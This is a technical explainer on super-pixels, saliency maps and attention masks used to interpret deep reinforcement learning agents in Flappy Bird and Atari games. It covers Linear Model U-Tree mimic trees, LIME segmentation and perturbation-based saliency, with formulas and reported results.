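# Super-pixel, saliency map and attention mask explanations of deep reinforcement learning agents in Flappy Bird and Atari games

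## What these agents see and what a pixel explanation shows

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make decisions by trial and error. The network receives a description of its situation, outputs an action, and gets a reward or penalty. Training then adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Games suit this training because they provide images, a few possible actions and a score. The trained network, called an agent, receives game frames and chooses actions. It can play better than people, but its developers may still be unable to tell what on the screen it responds to, because everything it has learned is stored in a large set of unlabelled numbers.

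Explainable reinforcement learning tries to find out why agents make the decisions they do. For agents that play from pixels, it has produced super-pixels, saliency maps and attention masks, which all mark places on the game screen as important to the agent's decision. *Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) shows all three side by side for Flappy Bird, a good running example because its rules fit in a paragraph.

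### Flappy Bird and the Atari games

Flappy Bird is a phone game in which the player, at each moment, either taps to make a bird flap or does nothing and lets it fall. Pairs of pipes scroll in from the right, one hanging from the top of the screen and one standing on the ground, with a gap between them at a random height. The game ends if the bird touches a pipe or the ground, and the score is the number of pairs of pipes cleared.

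According to Saulières's *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most experiments with saliency maps used games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s. Flappy Bird is an exception, and researchers use an imitation of it written in Python with pygame, a library for simple games. In 2021 Liu and colleagues studied Flappy Bird alongside two Atari games, the shooting games Space Invaders and Assault.

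Their Flappy Bird agent earned +0.1 for each time step, +1 for getting past a pipe, and −1 for a crash. The scheme comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Flappy Bird* (Chen, 2015), whose design they followed. Chen added the 0.1 bonus for staying alive because the score alone gives an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from. A bird that drops at once scores zero, and so does one that dies just short of the first pipe. The bonus made early training much faster. After 99,000 updates, Chen's agent averaged 1,681 pipes on the easy setting with the bonus and 28 without it, though the agent without the bonus did better for a while later in training.

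Three Atari games appear often in this literature. In Pong, two paddles hit a ball between them, and a player scores when the opponent misses. In Breakout, a paddle at the bottom bounces a ball up into a wall of bricks, and each brick the ball knocks out earns points. In Space Invaders, a ship at the bottom shoots at aliens overhead and shelters from their fire behind barriers.

### One frame on its way through the network

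The public code project *Using Deep Q-Network to Learn How To Play Flappy Bird* shows every step of the processing. The game draws a screen 288 pixels wide and 512 high, thirty times a second, on a plain black background because the original scenery slows training. The program shrinks this image to 80 by 80 pixels, turns it grey, and then turns every pixel white unless it is almost black, leaving white silhouettes of the bird, pipes and ground. Each input pixel covers 3.6 screen pixels across and 6.4 down, so the 100-pixel gap between the pipes becomes less than 16 rows high.

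Liu, Schulte and colleagues prepared their Flappy Bird frames in the same way in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (2018). Chen's version kept the shades of grey and used 84 by 84 pixels. Such details limit what an explanation can show. For example, an agent that receives only silhouettes cannot be using colour, even if the published figure shows green pipes.

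A single silhouette also shows where the bird is but not whether it is rising or falling, and as Chen points out, the agent needs the bird's speed to decide. So the program puts the newest frame together with the three before it. This frame stack is a block of 80 × 80 × 4 numbers. From its oldest frame to its newest it spans a tenth of a second, in which the pipes move twelve screen pixels to the left. (Chen stacked five frames, but four is the usual number.)

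The stack then enters the convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image; each filter responds to one local pattern, such as an edge, and outputs a coarser map of where that pattern occurs. In this program the layers work as follows:

| Step | Output |
|---|---|
| Frame stack | 80 × 80 × 4 |
| 32 filters of 8 × 8, moving four pixels at a time | 20 × 20 × 32 |
| Pooling, which keeps the largest of each four neighbouring values | 10 × 10 × 32 |
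| 64 filters of 4 × 4, moving two cells at a time | 5 × 5 × 64 |
| 64 filters of 3 × 3, moving one cell at a time | 5 × 5 × 64 |
| The same 1,600 numbers in a row, fed to a layer of 512 units | 512 |
| Output layer | 2 |

The layers given here are from the code that runs, and the project's written description differs somewhat. The two final numbers are the network's estimates for doing nothing and for flapping. The network has about 900,000 adjustable weights between the frame stack and those two numbers, and the link to particular pixels is lost early because each cell in the last 5 × 5 grid draws on a patch of up to 68 by 68 input pixels, most of the screen. A pixel explanation tries to trace the output back to places in the picture.

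### What the two numbers mean

The *state* is the information the agent has at one moment, which in Flappy Bird means the frame stack. An *action* is a move the agent can make, and the *reward* is the number the game returns after the action. A *policy* is a rule that assigns each state either an action or a probability for every action.

The *Q-value* of an action is the total discounted future reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

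$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots\right]$$

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Chen set it to 0.95, while the code project uses 0.99. A new pair of pipes arrives about every 36 frames, and a reward of +1 that far ahead adds 0.16 to the Q-value with Chen's setting and 0.70 with the code project's. The code project's agent therefore has much more reason to respond to a distant pipe.

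A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates a Q-value for every action and takes the one with the highest value. An actor-critic agent such as A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) learns a policy for picking actions together with an estimate of how good the current state is, which guides the policy's training. In the 2021 comparison, the Flappy Bird agent was a DQN, and the Space Invaders and Assault agents used A3C.

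That estimate of how good a state is has a name as well. The *value* V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent expects from state s if it plays on as usual. Subtracting it from the Q-value gives the *advantage* of an action:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose a DQN assigns a Q-value of 2.1 to flapping and 2.0 to doing nothing. It will flap, so the state's value is 2.1, the advantage of flapping is 0, and the advantage of doing nothing is −0.1. Nearly all of each Q-value reflects the bird's general prospects, and only the small difference between the two affects the choice. Liu and colleagues (2021) chose to explain advantages because they measure how good the particular action is and vary less than raw values.

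### Three ways of marking pixels

Researchers find super-pixels by training a decision tree to reproduce the agent's outputs, then highlighting the individual pixels that matter most in the tree's splitting rules. The term has an older, unrelated meaning in image processing, where it refers to a group of adjacent, similar pixels that a program treats as one unit.

A saliency map gives each screen location a score for how much the network's output changes when that location changes. A common method is to blur a small patch of the screen, run the network again, and repeat this across the image.

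A trained network produces an attention mask, an image of weights between 0 and 1 that marks the pixels or features kept for the decision. Some researchers train the mask after the agent has finished learning, and others build attention into the agent from the start.

Super-pixels, saliency maps and attention masks all show where the important parts of a frame are, but the viewer has to infer what about them matters. A bright patch between the bird and the upper pipe might reflect the bird's height, the pipe's edge or the distance between them. Speed is even harder to show because it has no location in a single frame and appears only as a difference between frames.

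### One decision or the whole policy

Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, define two distinctions that help to sort these methods. A local explanation concerns one decision, and a global explanation covers the behaviour of the whole model. An intrinsic explanation comes from a model built to be understandable, whereas a post-hoc explanation comes from analysing a model after training. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining agents with several goals, still describes these distinctions as the common way to divide the field.

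A saliency map is local and post-hoc. It describes one frame stack and must be recalculated for the next frame. A mimic tree is also post-hoc, but a single tree covers every state the agent might meet. The super-pixels taken from it are global when they show which pixels matter across the whole tree, and local when they come from the path that one frame takes through it. Puiutta and Veith list the 2018 tree method under both global and local. An attention mask is post-hoc if it was added after training and intrinsic if it was part of the agent throughout.

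This second distinction affects how far to trust a picture. When attention is part of the agent, the attention weights help compute the action, although that alone does not make the rest of the network understandable. A post-hoc picture comes from a separate procedure, which can be wrong about the agent even when the picture looks plausible. Researchers use *fidelity* to mean how well an explanation or a mimic model matches what the agent's network computes.

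Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers, found no agreement on how to classify the field, and sorts methods by what they are meant to explain: the policy, a sequence of moves, or a single action. Trees that imitate an agent go under the policy, because the tree is the main product and any explanation of a single action follows from it. They are the most common kind of stand-in model in the survey, with 17 works. Saliency maps go under single actions, with 32 works. Saulières counts attention masks as a type of saliency map, and they are the largest group with 15 works, ahead of 10 that disturb the image and 7 that use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the input. Grouping them makes sense if only the finished picture matters, but it hides the difference between the weight a network applies to a feature and the change in output when that feature is blurred.

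### Why an agent is harder to explain than an image classifier

Several of these techniques were first used on image classifiers, networks that name what is in a photograph. A viewer can check those explanations against the photograph's label. If the network answers "dog", a map that highlights the dog's head is at least sensible, while one that highlights the lawn means something has gone wrong. A Flappy Bird frame has no such label. In most positions, neither flapping nor waiting is the single correct action, and the agent was never trained on correct actions. It learned from the rewards that followed its own moves, so even the frames it saw depended on how it played.

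An agent's mistake can also come well before its penalty. In the code of *Using Deep Q-Network to Learn How To Play Flappy Bird*, one flap raises the bird 45 screen pixels over nine frames, and the agent has no action that pushes it down. If the bird flaps 30 pixels below the upper pipe as the pipe approaches, it will crash, even though the frame still shows clear space around it. Chen reports that almost all failures on the hardest setting were of this kind, with the bird flapping when it should have dropped. Explaining only the frame in which the bird crashes would therefore miss the decision that caused the crash.

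Finally, a Q-value combines the value of the state with the value of the action, unlike a classifier's score for "dog". For example, a moment after the doomed bird flaps, both of its Q-values are low because it will crash whatever it does next. Blurring the pipe above it may raise both sharply by the same amount. A saliency map based on Q-values would then show the pipe as highly important, even though the agent's choice between flapping and waiting has not changed. A map based on advantages would not highlight the pipe.

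## Super-pixels and the tree that imitates a Flappy Bird agent

Mimic learning trains a simple model to reproduce the outputs of a complicated one, so that people can study the simple model instead. Researchers had already built trees that copied networks for classification and prediction. In 2018 Liu and colleagues applied the idea to a network that outputs Q-values, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. Of their three test games, only Flappy Bird had images as input. The agent was a DQN, and the mimic tree had to produce the same two Q-values from the same stack of frames. Q-values give the tree more to learn from than the agent's moves would, because they also show how close the two actions were in value.

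### Gathering the examples

Liu and colleagues collected examples for the tree in two ways. In *experience training*, they saved the frame stacks and actions from the DQN's own training, then ran them through the finished network to get a Q-value for each. The labels therefore come from a skilled agent, even though many of the situations date from early in training, when it still played poorly. The method also requires a complete record of the agent's training, which takes up a lot of memory and may not be available to outsiders.

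*Active play* needs only the trained DQN. A program plays new games and records each frame stack, the action, the reward, the next frame stack and the DQN's Q-value for that action. It picks actions at random at first and gradually uses the DQN to pick more of them, so the training data include some unusual positions as well as many typical ones. The examples arrive in a stream, so the tree has to learn from one batch at a time. Standard tree-building methods cannot do this because they need the whole data set at once.

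### How the tree grows

The tree is called a Linear Model U-Tree, after an older family of trees for reinforcement learning. It starts as a single leaf and grows by splitting. Each split compares one pixel with a threshold, which in the black-and-white Flappy Bird frames means checking whether the pixel is white. The bird stays in the same column of the screen while the pipes move, so a white pixel in that column can indicate the bird's height. A frame stack follows the branches that match its pixels until it reaches a leaf.

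In an ordinary regression tree, a leaf holds one number, the average Q-value of the examples that ended up there. Liu and colleagues put a linear model in each leaf instead:

$$Q^{UT}(I_t \mid w_N, a_t) = w_{N0} + \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_{Nj}\, I_{tj}$$

Here $I_{tj}$ is the value of pixel $j$ at time $t$, $w_{Nj}$ is leaf $N$'s weight for that pixel, and $w_{N0}$ is a constant. If white counts as 1 and black as 0, the leaf's output is its constant plus the weights of all the white pixels. Each action has its own tree, so Flappy Bird needs one for flapping and one for doing nothing. Linear leaves can approximate a smooth function more closely than constant leaves, so the tree usually needs fewer of them.

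Training alternates between collecting and adjusting. The program first sends a batch of examples down the tree to their leaves. It then adjusts the weights in each leaf by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly changes them a little in the direction that reduces the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}(w_N) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \left(\hat{Q}_t - Q^{UT}(I_t \mid w_N, a_t)\right)^2$$

where $\hat{Q}_t$ is the DQN's own Q-value. If this improves the fit enough, the leaf stays as it is. Otherwise the program looks for a pixel to split on. It tries each candidate by dividing the leaf's examples into two groups, measures how much the Q-values vary within each group, and keeps the split that leaves the least variance. The new leaves start with their parent's weights. Liu and colleagues also tried a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution of Q-values in each group, but the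 variance test worked well and was much faster on large samples.

### From splits to starred pixels

Once the tree has finished growing, each split gets an influence score. For a split on pixel $f$ at node $N$, the score is

$$\mathrm{Inf}_f^N = \left(1 + \frac{w_{Nf}^2}{\sum_{j} w_{Nj}^2}\right)\left(\mathrm{var}_N - \sum_{c} \frac{\mathrm{Num}_c}{\sum_i \mathrm{Num}_i}\,\mathrm{var}_c\right)$$

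The first bracket raises the score according to the pixel's share of the squared weights in the node's linear model. The second bracket is the variance in Q-values that the split removes, with each child $c$ weighted in proportion to its number of examples, $\mathrm{Num}_c$.

Suppose the Q-values at a node have a variance of 0.50. A split on one pixel sends 60% of the examples to a child with variance 0.20 and 40% to a child with variance 0.30. The children's weighted average variance is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.24, so the split reduces the variance by 0.26. If the pixel's squared weight is a tenth of the sum of all the squared weights, its influence at this node is (1 + 0.1) × 0.26 = 0.286. A pixel's total influence is the sum of its scores over every node that splits on it.

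In Flappy Bird, the mean influence was 0.008, and Liu and colleagues treated any pixel with influence above the mean as a super-pixel. They drew one picture of all the super-pixels in the tree. For individual frame stacks, they put red stars only on the super-pixels along the path from the root to the leaf that the frame stack reached.

Under this formula, a pixel's share of the weights can at most double its score, and it usually adds very little because thousands of pixels share the total. The formula also doesn't account for how many frames reach a node, so a split in a rarely used branch can score as highly as one at the root. A pixel cannot get a star unless the tree splits on it, even though it may have a large weight in the linear models and change the predicted Q-value a good deal. A tree with 220 to 230 leaves, about the size of the one from active play, can split on fewer than 230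 of the 25,600 values in a frame stack.

A cut-off at the mean also marks some pixels for almost any tree, including one that copies the DQN badly. Relying on the stars therefore requires separate evidence that the tree copies the DQN well.

### How good the copy was

Liu and colleagues could fit only 20,000 Flappy Bird transitions in 32 gigabytes of memory. A transition is one step of play, so at thirty steps a second, 20,000 would last about eleven minutes. For experience training, they built each tree on 90% of these transitions and tested it on the other 10%. For active play, they trained on 30,000 transitions and tested on another 10,000. Every model then played 100 games.

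They compared their tree with CART, a standard regression tree, and with two versions of M5, one with a constant at each leaf and one with a linear model at each leaf.

| Model | Examples from | Mean absolute error in Q-value | Leaves | Average reward per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | – | – | – | 123.42 |
| Linear Model U-Tree | Active play | 0.024 | 220–230 | 103.32 |
| Linear Model U-Tree | Experience training | 0.019 | 578.5 | 97.62 |
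| CART | Experience training | 0.018 | 700.3 | 79.13 |
| M5, linear leaves | Experience training | 0.016 | 412.6 | 78.26 |
| M5, constant leaves | Experience training | 0.027 | 226.1 | 42.14 |

The M5 tree with linear leaves matched the DQN's Q-values most closely, yet it earned only 63% of the DQN's reward. The Linear Model U-Tree earned 79% after experience training and 84% after active play. The errors for the two kinds of training, 0.019 and 0.024, come from different test frames, so they are not strictly comparable. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference in play to the beginner's games in the training record. CART and M5 fit the whole record equally well, including positions a good player rarely reaches, while the Linear Model U-Tree fits recent examples more closely.

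A small error in the tree's Q-values can change the move. If its values for the two actions are off by 0.02 in opposite directions, it can reverse any choice where the DQN's values are less than 0.04 apart. A wrong flap also puts the bird in a position that the DQN might have avoided. The tree was trained on fewer examples of such positions, so it is more likely to choose the wrong move again.

The tree's 16% to 21% shortfall in reward means that it and the DQN must sometimes choose different moves. On those frames, the stars explain a move that the DQN did not make. Even when the two agree, the tree may have reached a similar Q-value from different pixels, because error and reward measure only the results of the computation. Liu and colleagues did not test whether changing the starred pixels changes the DQN's Q-values. The stars reliably show how the tree splits, but they are only a hypothesis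 about how the DQN decides. A reward of 103.32 also does not show that the starred pixels are enough to play well, since the linear models in the leaves use all the other pixels too.

### Where the stars fell

Across the whole tree, the most influential pixels were at the upper left of the screen, where the bird usually is. Liu and colleagues also showed two individual stacks of four frames, one from the start of a game and one from the middle. Most of the stars were in the first frame, which they describe as the most recent. They concluded that the tree mainly used this frame to locate the bird and the pipes, and used the other three for more information about the bird's position and speed.

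Relying mostly on the newest image is a sensible way to play Flappy Bird, but the older images may have few stars for another reason. The pipes move only about three input pixels over the whole frame stack, so the four images are nearly the same. Once the tree has split on a pixel in one image, splitting on the same pixel in another image removes little further variance, so that pixel gets a low score. The stars could therefore gather in one image even if the DQN used all four heavily.

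The tree also splits on pixels that separate high Q-values from low ones, which are not necessarily the pixels that separate flapping from waiting. A pipe that the bird will hit whether or not it flaps can therefore be starred in both trees. This is a good reason to imitate advantages instead, as Liu, Sun and colleagues did in 2021 with a tree that splits on features of objects.

The method is easier to judge in the other two games, where every input has a name. In Mountain Car, a car must roll back and forth between two slopes to build up enough speed to climb out of a valley. Velocity had an influence of 376.86 and position 171.28, which fits the physics of the game. These scores cannot be compared with Flappy Bird's 0.008, because influence grows with the spread of Q-values in a game. Liu and colleagues also read rules from the tree, such as pushing right when the car has almost stopped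 on the left slope. They gave no rules for Flappy Bird, where each rule would be a list of pixels that must be black or white.

### Later tests of the tree

Green and Sheppard, in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning* (2024), tested the method again with active play on three control problems that used named inputs instead of images. One was Cart Pole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They first had to change the training procedure, because leaves that inherited their parent's weights performed very poorly. Resetting the weights to small random values worked much better.

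For each problem, they trained two DQNs that played about equally well but differed in robustness, which is how much random noise their Q-values could take before play got worse. They then made copies of both. In Cart Pole, both DQNs scored the maximum of 500. Copies of the less robust DQN scored between 15 and 19, no better than an agent that moved at random, which scored about 21. Copies of the more robust one scored between 54 and 75. In 2018, Liu and colleagues had reported a far smaller gap in the same game, 147.91 for their tree against 175.52 for their DQN, though with a different DQN and implementation.

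Again, a copy whose Q-values were close to the agent's did not necessarily play well. With the heaviest pruning, the copy of the less robust Cart Pole agent had a median error of 1.13 and scored 15.2, while the copy of the more robust agent had a larger error, 1.34, but scored 74.9. The pattern was stronger in Mountain Car, where copies of the less robust agent had about a third of the error of the others but never reached the goal in a typical game. Green and Sheppard suggest that the tree's mistakes lead it into positions where the less robust DQN had not learned good Q-values either. If so, the quality of an explanation taken from the tree depends partly on the agent, and a low error alone does not show that the explanation is sound.

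They also tested *postpruning*, which removes branches that predict fresh examples worse than the node above them. It made the trees smaller and kept their Q-values at least as close to the DQN's. In one Cart Pole comparison, the average number of leaves fell from 116.6 to 77.0. Nobody has reported this test for Flappy Bird, but pruning would change the pixels' influence scores there, because removing a split also removes its contribution to them. Some of the stars could come from branches that had only fitted noise.

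Much of the other work on trees has moved away from single pixels or from copying Q-values. Saulières describes linear model trees that copy the policy directly, so each leaf gives an action. He also describes a 2020 method that approximates a DQN's Q-values with another kind of tree. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) fits decision trees and linear formulas to agents that play the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. Two of its formulas for Ms. Pac-Man have only six and eight terms. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) is also about turning a trained policy into a simpler model, and cites both the 2018 tree and the 2024 tests.

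A tree can also be the agent instead of imitating one. In *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025), a separate module turns the image into meaningful features, and a tree with short linear formulas in its leaves learns to play from them by reinforcement learning. The tree's splits are therefore part of the actual decision, but the module that extracts the features still needs a separate explanation.

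### Super-pixels as regions of an image

Liu and colleagues introduced their starred pixels with a citation to *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which uses "super-pixel" in its older sense of a region of similar pixels. The two meanings are easy to confuse, and Puiutta and Veith's survey applies the older definition to the tree's single pixels.

The method that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It also fits a simple model to a complicated one, but only for inputs close to the one it is explaining, and it works with any model because it needs nothing except inputs and outputs. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied it to DQNs that played Breakout, Space Invaders, Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite. On a Breakout frame of 84 by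 84 pixels, the method goes as follows:

1. A segmentation algorithm divides the frame into regions of neighbouring, similar pixels. With 200 regions, each has about 35 pixels on average.
2. LIME makes many altered copies of the frame, each with a random set of regions switched off. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed these regions out, and Huber and colleagues turned them black. A row of 200 ones and zeros, $z'$, records which regions are still on.
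3. The DQN processes each altered frame $z$, and LIME records the output $f(z)$, here the Q-value of the action it is explaining.
4. Each altered frame gets a weight $\pi_x(z)$, which is larger if the frame is more like the original frame $x$.
5. LIME fits a linear model $g$ that predicts the Q-value from the ones and zeros, by making this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\left(f(z) - g(z')\right)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

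The distance $D$ measures how far the altered frame is from the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The linear model has one coefficient per region. If a region's coefficient is 0.3, switching that region off lowers the predicted Q-value by 0.3. LIME then highlights the regions with the largest coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues limited their image explanations to ten regions to keep them readable.

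They also pointed out that such a model cannot express some reasons for a prediction. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of a sepia tint, no single region accounts for the label. A linear model also adds up each region's effect separately. In Breakout, the value of having the paddle at the left depends on whether the ball is coming down there, which a sum of one number for the paddle and another for the ball cannot represent.

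### How segmentation can lose the ball

LIME cannot highlight anything smaller than a region, and the segmentation algorithm draws the regions without any information about the agent. This is a problem for a ball a few pixels wide. Suppose the ball covers four pixels of a 35-pixel region and the rest is black background. If LIME switches regions off by turning them black, only the ball disappears. The region gets the right score, but the picture highlights an area almost nine times the size of the ball.

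The scores can also fail to show the ball's importance in other ways. If the ball's region includes part of the paddle or a few bricks, switching it off removes them all, and the score combines their effects. If a boundary splits the four-pixel ball in half, the DQN may respond almost normally when only one half is removed. Neither region then scores highly, even though removing the whole ball would matter a great deal.

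Some algorithms make such mergers more likely. Felzenszwalb segmentation, for example, joins any piece below a minimum size to a neighbour. In Huber and colleagues' tuning tests, the best Felzenszwalb setting that ran in under three seconds had a minimum of four pixels, so a ball of two or three pixels could not have been its own region. This setting also blurred the frame slightly before dividing it, which weakens the contrast between a small ball and its background.

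Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measured a similar loss in scanned pages. Networks that sort these pages by type often rely on a small printed identification code. They ran LIME on 60 pages, once with a region around each piece of text and once with regions from SLIC, a common algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position. With the text regions, LIME ranked the code first on 15 pages. With SLIC, the code was in the top five on only five of those 15 pages. On the other ten, its average rank was about 39, because SLIC had merged it with the surrounding background.

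The comparison with Breakout is imperfect. Telnoff and colleagues also switched regions off by turning them black, but on a mostly white page this adds a dark block as well as removing the code, whereas on a black game screen it adds nothing. Their results are more directly relevant to games with a coloured background, where a black patch would be an object the agent had never seen.

Telnoff and colleagues also repeated LIME on the same pages with new random samples. The rankings of regions had an average correlation between runs of 0.93 with text regions, 0.79 with SLIC and 0.43 with Quickshift, another common algorithm. Divisions with more regions generally needed more samples before the ranking settled, so cutting a frame more finely to give a ball its own region takes more computation. In Huber and colleagues' Atari tests, LIME took at most 3.87 seconds per frame with SLIC, which makes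 fairly large regions, and up to 33.64 seconds with Felzenszwalb.

Other comparisons confirm that the algorithm matters, but their results differ on which is best. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, compared four algorithms on biological images and found that Quickshift gave the poorest match to the areas a person had marked. This measures agreement with people, but a network may be using something else. *AttributionLab* (2023) tested under controlled conditions whether LIME was faithful to the model. LIME passed at both settings with regions from SAM, a neural network trained to outline objects, but failed at one setting with Felzenszwalb and at the other with Quickshift.

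No study here measured how often LIME fails to separate the ball from its surroundings in an Atari game, but in Huber and colleagues' benchmark LIME did better on Breakout than on the other games. This suggests that a highlighted region containing the ball can be useful even if a viewer cannot tell that the ball is what matters.

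## Saliency maps from blurring parts of the screen

LIME can only score the regions that a segmentation algorithm gives it. Saliency maps usually don't need segmentation because they score single pixels or points on a regular grid, regardless of what the image shows there. Most earlier saliency maps of game-playing agents used gradients. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) wanted maps that were easier to read, so in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* they made theirs by blurring the screen one patch at a time.

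### Gradient maps and why they are hard to read

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises a Q-value by 0.002, the gradient for that pixel is 0.2. The full table of gradients for every output and every pixel is the Jacobian, so these pictures are also known as Jacobian saliency maps. For a DQN, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, write the map as

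$$w = \left.\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s}\right|_{s_0}$$

where $s_0$ is the frame to explain and $w$ holds one number per pixel. For frames very close to $s_0$, the Q-value is roughly a weighted sum of the pixels, with $w$ as the weights. One pass forward through the network and one pass back give all the weights together, so the method is fast.

A gradient describes the effect of making each pixel very slightly brighter or darker. These changes produce faint specks and shading that the game never draws, and the network's response to them may have little to do with how it plays. In Pong, a useful explanation would show what happens when the agent can no longer tell where the ball is. A gradient can miss this effect, even if it is large. If the Q-value hardly changes when the ball dims slightly but drops when the ball disappears, the ball gets a low score.

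Researchers have tried several ways to improve gradient-based saliency maps. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients during the backward pass, and Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the coarse feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Sundar (2018), in *Transparency in Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, applied both to a DQN playing Ms. Pac-Man and found that they led to very different interpretations of the same frame. Sundar suggests that Grad-CAM suits classifiers better than agents, because a classifier learns features that go with each label, whereas an agent may choose "up" in many frames that have little in common.

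### The blur and the score

To test a location $(i,j)$, Greydanus and colleagues mix the current frame $I_t$ with a blurred copy of itself:

$$I'_t = B_t \odot M_{ij} + (1 - M_{ij}) \odot I_t$$

Here $I'_t$ is the altered frame, $B_t$ is the whole frame after a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of three pixels, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask $M_{ij}$ holds weights between 0 and 1 that peak at $(i,j)$ and fall off as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of five pixels. The altered frame is mostly blurred at the centre of the mask and unchanged far from it.

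Covering part of a frame with a plain grey square would be simpler than blurring it, but the square would add a new colour and new edges that the network might react to. A blur mainly makes the positions of objects less certain, and it affects small objects more than large ones. With these settings, a ball of four pixels on a black background fades to about 7% of its brightness at the centre of the mask, so the blur nearly erases it, while a large block of bricks only loses its sharp edges. If the ball scores higher than the bricks, part of the difference may come from the blur.

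The agents were A3C networks, which have two kinds of output. The actor produces a number called a logit for each action, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The critic estimates the value of the state. Greydanus and colleagues score each location separately for the two:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\| \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \right\|^2, \qquad S_{V}(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left( V(I_{1:t}) - V(I'_{1:t}) \right)^2$$

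In these formulas, $\pi_u$ stands for the logits, $I_{1:t}$ for all the frames up to the current one, and $I'_{1:t}$ for the same frames with a patch of the latest frame blurred.

Suppose an agent has three actions with logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.4, 1.2 and 0.5. The logits change by 0.6, 0.2 and 0 in size, so the actor's saliency at that location is half the sum of the squared changes, ½(0.36 + 0.04) = 0.20. The probability of the first action falls from 63% to 45%.

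Now suppose that blurring another patch adds 1 to all three logits. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the agent's action probabilities stay the same. The patch's score is still half of 1 + 1 + 1, or 1.5, which is more than seven times the ball's score. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did, but as a result, blurring a patch that is bright on the actor's map may not change the agent's play. Squaring also removes the sign, so the map cannot show whether the ball made the first action more or less likely.

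Scoring every pixel of an 80 by 80 frame would take 6,400 passes through the network. Greydanus and colleagues instead tested every fifth pixel in each direction, a 16 by 16 grid that takes 256 passes on blurred frames and one on the original. A video of 2,000 frames still needs 512,000 blurred passes. The researchers then enlarged the grid of scores to the size of the game screen and overlaid it in blue for the actor and red for the critic. Each blur spreads about as far as the gap between grid points, so the map cannot cleanly separate the ball from the paddle when they are about to touch.

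These agents received one grey frame at a time instead of a frame stack, and carried information forward in an LSTM (long short-term memory) layer of 256 units. The blur affects only the newest frame and leaves that memory intact. In a notebook with the same title as the paper, Greydanus (2017) computes the maps after loading the memory the agent had saved one frame earlier. If that memory already holds the ball's position and speed, blurring the ball in the newest frame may change very little.

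### What the maps showed in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout

Greydanus and colleagues trained one agent per game, each on 40 million frames. All three agents played well above the human baseline. The researchers then watched videos of the agents with the saliency maps added and noted anything that stood out.

The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. In the saliency maps, almost nothing but the agent's own paddle was salient as the ball approached, not even the ball. After the winning shot, when neither paddle could affect the outcome any more, saliency centred on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that always beat this predictable opponent, rather than luring it to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top, as they had thought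 from ordinary videos. They also concluded that the agent would not be robust against a different opponent.

Another possible explanation is that the agent uses its LSTM to remember the ball's path. It would then not need the newest image of the ball, even if every move depended on the ball. The saliency map cannot distinguish this from a memorised routine. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) argue in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that saliency maps are better for suggesting such hypotheses than for confirming them.

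In Space Invaders, the maps suggested that the agent aimed at individual aliens rather than just firing into the thickest groups, which was unclear from the game alone. One alien became salient for the actor while the critic's saliency was still on an alien that the agent had just shot. The agent then fired at the new target, which became salient for the critic shortly before the reward arrived. The area above the ship was often salient for both the actor and the critic, perhaps because it shows whether the ship has cover or a clear shot.

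Strong Breakout agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so the ball bounces around behind the bricks and quickly knocks out many of them. Greydanus and colleagues expected possible tunnel sites to be salient from early in the game. Instead, the critic's map showed little saliency until a single frame, when the far left of the wall lit up and stayed lit for the next 70 frames. They say the agent entered a "tunneling mode". This evidence comes from the critic, so it shows when the tunnel began to affect the expected reward. The agent could have been steering the ball to the left before that.

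### How the maps changed during training

Greydanus and colleagues also saved copies of each network every ten million frames and compared their maps. In Breakout, saliency was spread out at first, but later the actor's map focused on the ball and paddle, while the critic's focused on the upper left corner, where the tunnel goes. Half-trained Space Invaders agents seemed to spray bullets upwards, and their maps highlighted the shield in front of the ship. With more training, the maps highlighted targets, including the high-value ship at the top of the screen. In Pong, the maps changed little, with saliency shifting slightly towards the ball.

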